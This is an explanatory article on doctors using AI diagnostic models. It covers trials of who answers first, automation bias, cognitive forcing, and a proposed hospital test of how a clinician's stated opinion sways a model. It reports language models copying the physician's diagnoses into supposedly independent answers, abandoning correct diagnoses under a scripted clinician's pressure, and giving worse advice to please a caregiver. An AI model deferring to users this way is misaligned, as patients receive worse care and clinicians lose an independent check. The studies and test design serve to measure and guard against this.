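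The 27 doctors in the model-first group pasted the case into the model and read its five diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. The 43 in the doctor-first group first wrote their answers without the model, using ordinary resources such as Google or UpToDate, an online medical reference. They then pasted both the case and their answers into the model, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written.

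Two physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen points were for listing plausible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, and only four were for the final diagnosis and next steps. A score of 85% therefore doesn't mean doctors diagnosed 85% of patients correctly.

| Answers | Average score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 85% | 108 cases |
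| Doctor first, after using the model | 82% | 146 cases |
| Conventional resources | 75% | The doctor-first group's initial answers to the same 146 cases |
| Model alone | 87% | 30 of the model's answers from the model-first group |

No separate group worked without the model. The rise from 75% to 82% compares the same doctors before and after they used the model, and some of it could come from looking at each case twice. The gap between 75% and 85% is a fairer test because it compares randomised groups. But the doctor-first group had watched a demonstration of the procedure and knew they could revise their answers, which may have made their initial answers less thorough.

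The paper reports the model's score when working alone as 90% in the summary, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 90% is probably the median rounded up, although it appears in the summary alongside averages for the doctors. On any of these figures, the model alone scored slightly higher than the doctors who used it, but the difference could be due to chance.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had used the same cases and scoring in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, but with an ordinary version of GPT-4, which did not significantly improve doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their customised instructions for the difference, but their doctors were also more used to the technology. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

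### Which order scored higher

The model-first group's total score was 3.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most affect a patient. That is about a third of a point out of four. But this was one of several secondary outcomes. The statistical test also treated every case as independent, even though each doctor answered three or four, so the interval should probably be wider.

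In the doctor-first group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the model, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12 (8%). Eight cases went from no points to full marks. Eleven of the 12 falls were by a single point, and some of those could reflect inconsistent grading. The same count isn't possible for the model-first group, because those doctors never recorded what they would have answered alone. It is therefore impossible to tell from the data whether any of them abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the model.

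The model-first advantage also depends on how good the model is. In this trial, the model scored well above doctors working unaided, so a doctor who simply followed it would usually have done better. The researchers did not plant any wrong advice to test its effect.

### The doctor's diagnoses in the model's answer

Everett and colleagues intended the doctor-first order to produce two independent opinions, but the model received the physician's answers along with the case, as the models did in later tests by Lopez and colleagues. The person running the sessions noticed signs that the model was using the physician's answers, and the team then checked 58 cases, 29 from each group.

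The researchers checked whether the model's supposedly independent answer included the three diagnoses that each of the 29 doctors in the doctor-first group had initially written. It included all three in 48% of cases. When they looked for the same doctors' diagnoses in answers from the model-first group, where the model had not seen them, they found all three in one case of 29 (3%). The model's next steps included all of the doctor's in 52% of cases in the doctor-first group and 24% in the comparison with the model-first group.

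Both sets of answers came from the same model and concerned the same patients, so natural agreement between doctor and model can't explain the gap. The doctor's list almost certainly changed the model's answer. The effect's size is less certain, because the sample covered only two of the six cases and the team chose the analysis after noticing the pattern. The effect also appeared beyond those cases, in a larger reanalysis by Lopez and colleagues, where the share of answers with at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

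The check can't show whether the copying did any harm, because it counted shared diagnoses but didn't assess whether they were right or whether the model had left out a better one to make room for them. In a survey afterwards, 97% of the doctor-first group agreed that seeing the model's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list, but some of that confidence may have come from seeing the model repeat their own diagnoses.

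### When the model is wrong

Putting the model first prevents this copying, but the doctor may then anchor on the model. Everett and colleagues suspect that a model is more persuasive when it goes first, although they did not measure this.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied the question with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. The software worked from the image alone, so the radiologist's opinion could not affect it. Radiologists who recorded provisional answers before seeing the software's estimates agreed with it less often than those who saw the estimates from the start, whether the software was right or wrong. They rarely revised their provisional answers and found the software less useful. The order made little difference for life-threatening findings.

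Trials with deliberately wrong advice show how far doctors can follow a model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop on those cases averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model.

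The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from doctors missing good advice rather than being harmed by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than with no AI advice.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

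Software could hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, but doctors may also react when a prediction is withheld. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) replaced inaccurate predictions with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. This reduced the harm overall but led clinicians to miss more of the conditions that were present.

### What shows up in hospitals

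Doctors' behaviour may also change as they get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists after their employer installed software that detects pulmonary embolisms. When the software flagged a clot, they disagreed with it nearly 30% of the time at first and about 13% of the time by the second year. We can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether they had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped checking as carefully.

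*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a field trial at two hospitals in western China, in which the researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a model. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients to see a specialist directly or to talk to a chatbot first, with or without staff help. The chatbot took a history and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. This was a model-first design because the specialists read the report before the patient came in, spending an average of 15 seconds on it.

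Tao and colleagues then tested whether a classifier could tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used the chatbot. It did hardly better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. They call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

It is good evidence that the doctors did not paste in text wholesale. But a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may change only a word or two, and a test of how notes differ in general could easily miss that. Many notes were also blank. Two-thirds of all the chatbot's diagnoses matched the specialist's note and at most 5.7% conflicted with it, so at least 92% matched where the specialist had written something. The doctors may have reached those diagnoses independently or taken them from the report. In the end-of-shift questionnaires, 63 of the 111 specialists named the preliminary diagnoses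 among the chatbot's most valuable features, which suggests that they paid attention to these diagnoses.

### The order doctors follow

When free to choose, many doctors seem to form their own view before consulting AI. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, 15 of whom used AI at least several times a week. The trainees typically described thinking about a patient and then using a language model to check or challenge their conclusions. Fourteen used it as a source of ideas, and nine used it to verify an assessment they had already made.

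One trainee admitted that, having already thought about the case, they "really just want it confirmed". The trainee explained that in hospital you can call a senior physician, but in general practice you are on your own. A model that repeats the doctor's view does most harm here, because it replaces the colleague who might have disagreed. If the doctor thinks first, the model's opinion stays independent only if the doctor leaves their conclusion out of the prompt.

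The interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and a habit of thinking first may sound better than it is. Nearly all the trainees said the decision remained theirs, but three described a case in which the model strongly influenced them, or nearly did.

### Committing separately

Another design would record the doctor's and the model's answers independently, then show the doctor where they disagree. For the man with back pain, the software would send the model his temperature, pulse, blood results and history, without the referral line or the doctor's opinion, and hide the model's answer from the doctor. The doctor writes "muscle strain" and a plan for painkillers. The software then shows that the model ranked a spinal abscess first because of the fever and recent skin infection. The doctor can examine the man's spine again and order a scan, or explain why not. The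 software keeps both original answers, so a hospital can later count how often the model corrected the doctor and how often it misled them.

An invented example shows how much independence helps. Suppose each of 100 patients has either a strain or an abscess, and the doctor and the model are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. In the second row, the model copies the doctor's diagnosis in half the cases.

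| | Model rightly challenges the doctor | Model wrongly challenges the doctor | Both agree on the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Model copies half the time | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Copying halves the number of disagreements and triples the number of patients for whom both the doctor and the model seem to support the same wrong diagnosis. Separate answers catch more mistakes, but they also present the doctor with 16 mistaken challenges. The design helps only if the doctor accepts challenges more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. A doctor who accepts ten of the 16 correct challenges and four of the 16 mistaken ones would diagnose 86 patients correctly instead of 80.

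Having the doctor answer first seems to add little time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added an average of 57 seconds per case to about ten and a half minutes, a difference that chance could explain. The difference was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. Fogliato and colleagues found no added time. A larger drawback may be that the doctor starts without the model's suggestions, which could have widened their thinking. This is one possible reason the model-first group made better final decisions. In an emergency, waiting for the doctor to type an answer could also delay a useful warning.

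The two answers are never fully independent, because both rest on the same notes and on what the doctor thought to ask. Software can keep the doctor's final opinion out of the request much more easily than it can remove every earlier opinion from a record.

Researchers have tested parts of this design. Six doctors in Everett's trial departed from the instructions, and some of them pasted in only the case. This accidentally gave them an independent opinion, but they were too few to analyse. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study committed to their findings separately from the software, but they were reading X-rays of dogs. Outside medicine, Yan (2026) randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before or after reading fixed AI advice (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*). When the advice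 was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing the answer experts preferred. When it was good, their odds were 0.82 times as high, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13, so a moderate disadvantage is possible.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with doctors and a language model. Five junior specialists in hormone disorders diagnosed 82 difficult cases alone, then reviewed the answers of PULSE, a model that had analysed the same cases separately, and diagnosed them again. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes. Their final accuracy was 48% to 56%, while junior specialists working alone averaged 35%. Another three junior specialists and three less experienced doctors saw the model's answers alongside the cases from the start, and were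 45% to 62% accurate.

The specialists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing PULSE's answer did not end up more independent of it. PULSE was wrong in 35 of the 82 cases, and the published percentages imply that each of these five specialists finished with the correct diagnosis in at most three of the 35. The doctors who saw its answers from the start were each right in between three and 14. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite. The order may not be the cause, because the groups were small and differed in experience, and the paper does not describe random assignment. PULSE also gave reasons and supporting literature, which may be harder to resist than the probabilities shown to the radiologists in Fogliato's study.

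## Cognitive forcing: trials of making people reconsider

Doctors who commit to a diagnosis before they see a model's answer have thought for themselves, but they may then hold on to that diagnosis. Cognitive forcing is meant to make them question it. The Canadian emergency physician Pat Croskerry proposed the idea in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and are highly preventable. He said doctors could learn to interrupt them through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. He described universal, generic and specific strategies, and hoped that teaching them would "inoculate" doctors against error.

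*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) includes cognitive forcing strategies in a wider group of forcing functions, which differ in how much they depend on the person. If a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards, staff there can't make the dangerous mistake of giving one by accident. A rule such as "if the patient has this, do that" still depends on someone following it. A cognitive forcing strategy depends most on the clinician, who has to remember it and apply it deliberately.

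### One confused patient

*To Err is Human* (Mithoowani, Toma and colleagues) describes a case that shows how the main forms differ. Paramedics found a 30-year-old homeless man confused in the street, with empty alcohol bottles nearby. Emergency staff treated him for alcohol withdrawal with several doses of lorazepam, a sedative, which did little. Hours after his admission he was sweating and agitated, and the doctor on call ordered more lorazepam. The man became harder to rouse. The doctor then checked his blood sugar, which was dangerously low at 1.1 mmol/L, and he improved after intravenous glucose.

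| Form | Example | How it could have helped him |
|---|---|---|
| General question | "What else could this be?" | Prompts the doctor to think of low blood sugar, a head injury or an infection |
| Rule for a known trap | Never diagnose withdrawal in a confused patient without a blood sugar result | Finds the low blood sugar on arrival |
| Checklist | A printed list of causes of confusion | Includes low blood sugar even if the doctor has forgotten it |
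| Diagnostic time-out | Stop and rethink at fixed points, or when treatment isn't working | Reopens the diagnosis when lorazepam fails |

The general question works only if the doctor can think of the answer. A doctor can follow the rule without that insight because whoever wrote it already knew about the trap, but the rule protects only against that trap. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* gives a similar pair of examples. A doctor can ask what the second most likely diagnosis is for any patient, and a hospital's emergency team can run the same heart tests and chest X-ray on every deteriorating adult with chest pain. In First10EM's *Cognitive errors in medicine*, an emergency doctor describes trying to take two time-outs with every patient, one before entering the first orders and one before discharge.

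Croskerry and colleagues also list ways to avoid a misleading first impression altogether. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, which would keep a label like "SOB/CHF" from shaping their first questions. Their 2013 list cites no published example of this practice or of several others, including ruling out the worst case first.

### Teaching doctors to expect bias

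In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested the teaching on 191 senior medical students in Canada during four-week emergency medicine placements. The first eight groups (145 students) attended a 90-minute seminar, and the next three (46 students) had the time for private study. The seminar covered two biases: ending the search after finding one diagnosis, and choosing a common disease that comes easily to mind over an uncommon one that fits better. Students practised countering them on cases with X-rays or heart tracings. The exam, more than three weeks later, included six test cases.

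| Type of case | Result measured | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two diagnoses | Looked for the second | 52% | 48% |
| Only one diagnosis | Named a second anyway | 64% | 77% |
| Uncommon diagnosis | Found it | 45% | 45% |

Chance could explain all the differences. The cases with only one diagnosis tested whether forcing has the side effect of making people find diagnoses that don't exist. The seminar did not make this more common. But both groups named a second diagnosis more often when there was none than they searched for one when there was, so their searching cannot have depended much on the case findings.

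The researchers did not randomise the students, and the comparison group was small. For the uncommon diagnoses, a rough 95% interval calculated from the published percentages runs from 16 points worse with the seminar to 17 points better, so a useful effect is still possible. Sherbino and colleagues also suggest that beginners already reason slowly and have few quick intuitions to interrupt. If so, experienced doctors might benefit more.

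Other trials have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which Jenkins trained mental health professionals in cognitive errors and ways to counter them. They made fewer mistakes on written cases about bipolar disorder in children. The training covered only one condition, so it may also have improved their knowledge of that condition. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a non-randomised study by Chew and colleagues, in which final-year students who had learned about bias did better than others on five cases with biases built in.

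### Prompts on the screen

Doctors may forget what a seminar taught them by the time they need it, so O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, prompted people as they worked. Their tool, SLOW, has four prompts: "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link" for the evidence, "Opposite" for the case against the diagnosis, and "Worst case scenario". Medical students and doctors from several countries answered ten online cases designed to trigger biases. After each case, half of them had to complete a checklist based on SLOW before they could continue.

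Participants with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. In one case about diagnostic momentum, four of 37 people reached the correct answer with the checklist and three of 37 without it. In another that combined momentum with framing, 11 people were correct with the checklist and 15 without it.

The researchers had planned for 168 participants but analysed only 76 of the 300 they recruited, mostly because people quit after a question or two. Even with this small sample, the 95% interval (0.94 cases fewer to 0.45 more) excludes the gain they had hoped for, which was one more correct case out of ten. The drop-outs are a bigger problem, because people who stay to the end of a tedious online test may not be typical of doctors. The checklist also added only 113 seconds over all ten cases, a difference that chance could explain. O'Sullivan and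 Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through it.

The researchers also interviewed 20 students and doctors in Edinburgh, who thought aloud as they solved the cases, and three-quarters of them used SLOW. The tool looked better in these interviews. Considering the opposite led to safer plans, though it did not necessarily correct a wrong diagnosis. For the man with back pain, a doctor might still write "muscle strain" but tell him to come straight back if his legs feel weak. The trial counted only correct answers, so it would not have detected this benefit. But the interviews are weak evidence for it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield warn that their own confirmation bias might tempt them to explain away the trial.

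The evidence on diagnostic checklists is also mixed. Mithoowani and colleagues report that checklists did not significantly reduce errors in one randomised trial, except in a small subgroup of emergency patients, but did help doctors reading heart tracings in two studies.

### Reflecting on the findings

Mithoowani and colleagues report that telling doctors to go slowly, or letting them review their diagnoses, made little or no difference. But some studies found better accuracy when doctors had to write down each possible diagnosis and the findings for and against it.

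In structured reflection, which Sílvia Mamede and colleagues have developed in a series of experiments, the doctor lists the findings that support the first diagnosis, those that count against it, and those that should be there but aren't. The doctor then does the same for each alternative and judges which is most likely. For the confused man, the sweating, agitation and empty bottles support alcohol withdrawal, while the poor response to lorazepam counts against it. Confusion, sweating and agitation fit low blood sugar just as well. A blood sugar result would help distinguish the two, and listing the findings makes it obvious that this result is missing.

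A warning about anchoring would not have pointed to that test. Warnings also rely on doctors noticing when they are anchored, whereas anyone can fill in a list. But reflection only helps people use what they already know. A doctor who doesn't know that low blood sugar causes sweating would have nothing to write beside it.

Mithoowani and colleagues summarise one of these experiments, in which 36 trainee doctors first read cases with the diagnoses attached and then diagnosed new ones. The second-year trainees did worse on new cases that resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause. This is availability bias, the tendency to favour whatever diagnosis comes to mind most easily. Reflection improved their accuracy. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* reports gains among senior doctors working on kidney cases. About a third of their final diagnoses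 were still wrong, although each case contained enough information for a correct diagnosis. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from having a second try.

Knowledge might also protect doctors who get no prompt while making a diagnosis. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, had 91 trainees in eight Brazilian teaching hospitals spend two hours on the reflection exercise. Half listed features that distinguish between diseases that cause jaundice, and half did the same for diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. They then compared their lists with experts' lists.

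A week later, in what they believed was an unrelated study, they each saw a case of either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three looked like hepatitis and three like bowel disease, but all had other causes. The table shows average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Had studied this group of diseases | Had studied the other group |
|---|---|---|
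| Had just seen a look-alike | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Had not seen a look-alike | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Seeing a look-alike lowered accuracy from 0.36 to 0.24 on diseases the trainees had not studied, and made almost no difference on diseases they had. Studying raised accuracy by 0.16 when trainees had seen a look-alike (95% interval 0.05 to 0.27) and by 0.05 when they had not. Mamede and colleagues conclude that the exercise counteracted the bias. But based on the published figures, the p-value for the difference between those two gains is 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance. The exercise may instead have made the trainees better at diagnosing these diseases in general, which would still be useful.

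Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, instead measured what 62 Dutch trainees already knew. After seeing a look-alike, the half with less knowledge of the distinguishing features repeated the earlier diagnosis in an average of 0.97 out of four cases, compared with 0.35 for the half with more. Without a look-alike, the averages were 0.61 and 0.52. Both halves spent about 79 seconds on each misleading case, so the better-informed trainees did not do better by thinking longer. The researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so the two halves may have differed in other ways.

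### Bias and knowledge together

These experiments make it hard to treat bias and ignorance as rival explanations. An irrelevant case biased the diagnoses of doctors with similar training, but the effect was smaller among those who knew the diseases well. Mamede has worked on both explanations, writing the 2013 catalogue of debiasing strategies with Croskerry and then leading the experiments on knowledge.

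Croskerry still holds that the main cognitive failures are in judgement and reasoning. In *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023) support this conclusion with several studies in which lack of knowledge was not a significant source of error. One of them, Mark Graber and colleagues' review of 100 errors, attributed only about 3% to missing knowledge. Mamede and colleagues argue in the Dutch study, however, that such reviews can show what went wrong in a doctor's reasoning but not why. A doctor may overrate a finding because of a bias or because they never learned what else could cause it.

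The practical disagreement is about whether to teach clinicians about bias or about specific clinical problems. A 90-minute seminar on bias would apply to every disease if it worked, whereas two hours on the causes of jaundice helps only with jaundice and probably needs repeating. Martínez and Martínez add that different biases may need different remedies. They suggest that a short delay or a second starting point may be enough to counter anchoring, while confirmation bias requires a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured diagnosis.

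Both of Mamede's 2020 experiments tested the influence of a recent case, not of a label that passes from note to note, and the researchers say it is unclear whether knowledge protects against other biases. The setting is also a limitation. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* notes that most studies of doctors' thinking have been experiments or simulations, without interruptions or waiting patients.

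### Forcing for people who use AI

A model's suggestion can become the first diagnosis that a doctor fixes on, so researchers have tested cognitive forcing on people who use AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early experiment outside medicine. In it, 199 people tried to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by swapping ingredients, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

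These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. In a hospital, the staff who most need the extra step may therefore be the ones who resent it and click through.

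Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in medicine with a randomised trial of a two-part nudge, a prompt that steers people without removing any choice. They gave 72 physicians six written cases and planted errors in three. The other three cases matter just as much, because a nudge could help doctors resist wrong advice by making them distrust all advice, which would hurt them when the advice is right.

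The proportion of errors matters as well. Suppose a nudge raises accuracy by 10 percentage points when a model is wrong and lowers it by 2 points when the model is right. If w is the share of cases in which the model is wrong, the average gain is

10w − 2(1 − w),

which is positive only when w is above one in six. In a trial where half the cases contain errors, the nudge would raise average scores by 4 points. In a clinic where the model is wrong 10% of the time, it would lower them by 0.8. The average result of such a trial therefore can't tell a hospital whether to use the nudge, but the separate results for right and wrong advice can.

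Software can also suggest alternatives before the doctor settles on a diagnosis. Mithoowani and colleagues cite a study in which physicians received a computer's list of possible diagnoses before they evaluated the patient, and their diagnoses were 1.31 times more likely to be correct. Like a checklist, the list saves the doctor from having to think of every disease unaided.

### A model told to disagree

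Developers can apply forcing to the model itself by running several copies (agents) and telling one to argue against the others. Ke and colleagues (2024) tried this on 16 case reports in which biased thinking had led doctors to the wrong diagnosis. GPT-4 agents played the members of a medical team, including one that made the final diagnosis and a devil's advocate that challenged it. With the best combination of roles, the first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs (five for each case). After the discussion, the correct diagnosis was among the top two in 61 runs (76%).

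That is a large improvement, but every first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong, so it could not measure how often discussion overturns a correct one. In ordinary practice, most first diagnoses may be right. Suppose a model is correct for 80 patients out of 100, and discussion corrects 76% of its 20 mistakes, a gain of about 15 patients. The gain disappears if discussion also overturns 15 of the 80 correct diagnoses, or 19%. This is plausible, because in tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o nearly always gave up a correct diagnosis when a scripted clinician argued for a wrong one. A model may respond differently to another agent than to a clinician, but a devil's advocate is likewise there to argue against the first diagnosis.

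A second copy of a model tends to miss the same things as the first because it has the same training and usually reads the same notes, so it is not an independent critic in the way a second doctor can be. Lopez and colleagues tried a majority vote, which would have removed nearly all of GPT-4o's potentially fatal steps if the copies had made unrelated mistakes, but it did not.

Telling a copy to disagree does not fix this. If it objects to every diagnosis, right or wrong, its disagreement is no evidence that a diagnosis is wrong. The objection may still be useful if it includes something the doctor can check. For the man with back pain, "a muscle strain does not explain a temperature of 38.1 °C" is more useful than "this may not be a muscle strain." A copy may produce such a specific objection even when the first copy missed the problem, because finding a flaw in a proposed answer is a different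 task from coming up with one.

A critic model from another developer might have different blind spots. Any critic should receive only the neutral version, so that the referral line can't mislead it too.

### What reconsidering costs

The SLOW checklist added only about 11 seconds per case, but that may be because people hardly used it. Writing out the evidence for and against several diagnoses must take longer, and few emergency doctors would have time to do it for every patient.

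Extra tests may be a bigger drawback. A blood sugar test needs a drop of blood and about a minute, so a rule to test every confused patient is easy to accept. But if doctors consider the worst possible cause of every sore back, they will often think of an abscess or a cancer. Scanning all those patients would delay scans for people who need them urgently and would turn up harmless abnormalities that lead to more tests. A rule for back pain therefore needs a trigger, such as a fever or a recent infection.

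The trials provide the least evidence about how often people abandon correct diagnoses. In the Brazilian experiment, every test case that looked like hepatitis or bowel disease turned out to be something else, so a trainee who had only learned to distrust the resemblance would have done well. On a ward, a patient who looks like the last one with hepatitis may well have it too. Taking a time-out only when something doesn't fit would put fewer correct diagnoses at risk than taking one for every patient. The confused man's doctors had such a signal when several doses of lorazepam hardly helped him.

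## A paired test to run before a model is used

Before any patient depends on a model, a hospital can test how easily a clinician's opinion sways it. The hospital gives the model the same cases with and without the opinion and counts the answers that change. Lopez and colleagues ran this test mainly on published cases, but a hospital would use cases from its own patients and the product its staff would work with.

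### Five versions of each case

The first step is to collect cases with a confirmed diagnosis. The confirmation should come from a scan, a culture, an operation or another source independent of the first doctor's label, because a discharge code may only repeat an early guess. Exam questions are a poor substitute because the size of the effect depends on the cases. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, the gap in accuracy between wrong advice from clinicians and wrong advice from neighbours was 27 percentage points on a set of skin cases and 22 points on the MedQA exam questions. For Med42-70B, the gap reached 58 points on the skin cases.

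Some of the patients should have the harmless diagnosis. If every patient with back pain in the test had an abscess, a model that always flagged an abscess would get a perfect score.

Staff then make a neutral version of each case by removing triage labels, referral lines and doctors' impressions, and by cutting the record off before anyone acted on a suspicion, as in the tests of the sepsis score. The other four versions each add one sentence to the neutral version.

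| Version | Sentence added for the man with back pain | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | How well the model does on the findings alone |
| Correct opinion | "The family doctor thinks this is a spinal abscess." | Whether the model accepts good advice |
| Wrong opinion | "The family doctor thinks this is a muscle strain." | Whether it gives up a correct diagnosis |
| Unnamed source | "Someone thinks this is a muscle strain." | Whether the doctor's authority adds to the effect |
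| Stated doubt | "The family doctor thinks this is a muscle strain but is unsure." | Whether admitting doubt protects the answer |

The sentences should otherwise match word for word, because firmer wording probably explained much of the gap between clinicians and neighbours in the earlier experiment. They should also leave out reasons, because a stated reason can misdescribe the findings. A risk score that uses only structured entries needs a different test, in which staff add or remove an order, such as one for antibiotics, and recalculate the score.

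Clinicians who haven't seen the model's answers should then confirm that the findings are the same in every version. Software alone can't do this reliably. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, point out that common similarity measures can score "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as highly similar. They had a language model reword 200 medical questions in ten ways each, and used other software to check that each rewording and its original implied each other. Of the 1,776 rewordings that passed, a clinician accepted 1,761.

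Checking is harder when the added text makes a medical claim. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added false statements to exam questions, such as an invented exception to a treatment rule. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers judged that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of 89 reviews. In the rest, a model may have been right to change its answer. A hospital should drop such cases before running the test.

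### Running the whole product

The hospital should test the complete product, including its standing instructions and anything it retrieves from records or guidelines, because these can change the result. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) tested four models on prescribing opioids after surgery. Adding two more answer options to otherwise unchanged cases lowered dose accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The drop was still 14 points when the models could consult guidelines.

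Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, also found that scores may depend on how testers reach a product. When they typed the questions for a small set of cases into several products by hand, the scores were lower than in automated tests wherever they could compare the two. The tests took place on different dates, which may explain some of the difference.

Retrieval can also spoil the comparison. If the product searches the patient's record and finds the original referral letter, the label gets into the neutral version too. The hospital needs test records without the label, and a fresh session for every question so that nothing carries over from an earlier version of the same case.

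The hospital should run each version several times, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, but varied more in the rest. The hospital should average over the runs rather than take a majority vote, which would count a case as correct even if two answers in five were wrong. A clinician who asks once could get one of those wrong answers.

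Testing with a single message may also miss most of the problem. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal et al., 2026) tested models on 450 cases in which a simulated caregiver, either a relative or a pet owner, asked for worse care than the patient needed. Among the cases Claude Sonnet 5 had answered appropriately when the caregiver stated no preference, it gave inappropriate advice in its first reply in 7.1%. The figure rose to 42.0% after one follow-up message and 70.2% after four. The study simulated caregivers rather than clinicians, but a doctor can also repeat an opinion. The hospital should add a follow-up message to each version, with a neutral follow-up for comparison.

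Running each of the five versions of 200 cases five times produces 5,000 answers, not counting the follow-ups. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical benchmarks and models, estimates average costs of $0.064 a task for GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.12 for Claude Fable 5.1, or about $320 and $20,600 for 5,000 tasks. A single diagnosis should cost less, because some of those tasks involve many steps in a patient's record. Clinicians' time may be the larger expense, since checking the 800 altered versions at two minutes each would take about 27 hours.

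### Thirty lost and ten gained

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | Correct answers with the opinion, minus correct answers without it |
| Harmful switches | Cases right in the neutral version and wrong with the wrong opinion |
| Helpful switches | Cases wrong in the neutral version and right with the correct opinion |
| Adoption | Share of answers that give the suggested diagnosis, minus the share that give it in the neutral version |
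| Harm-weighted errors | Errors multiplied by a weight for how badly each could hurt the patient |

Suppose a hospital tests 200 cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, the next table uses one run of each version, plus a second neutral run. The model gets 160 right in its first neutral run.

| Compared with the first neutral run | Right both times | Lost | Gained | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
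| Second neutral run | 152 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Wrong opinion | 130 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

With the wrong opinion, the model gets 140 cases right, so its accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. The net loss of 20 cases combines 30 correct diagnoses lost with 10 gained in other patients. Those gains don't help the patients whose correct diagnoses were lost. They are also probably mostly due to chance, because a wrong opinion doesn't supply the right answer and the second neutral run also gained eight.

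Chance also explains some of the losses. Any group of cases that a model got right once will include some lucky answers, and the model got eight of the 160 wrong when it was run again without any opinion. The wrong opinion therefore accounts for about 22 of the losses, or 14% of the 160 cases.

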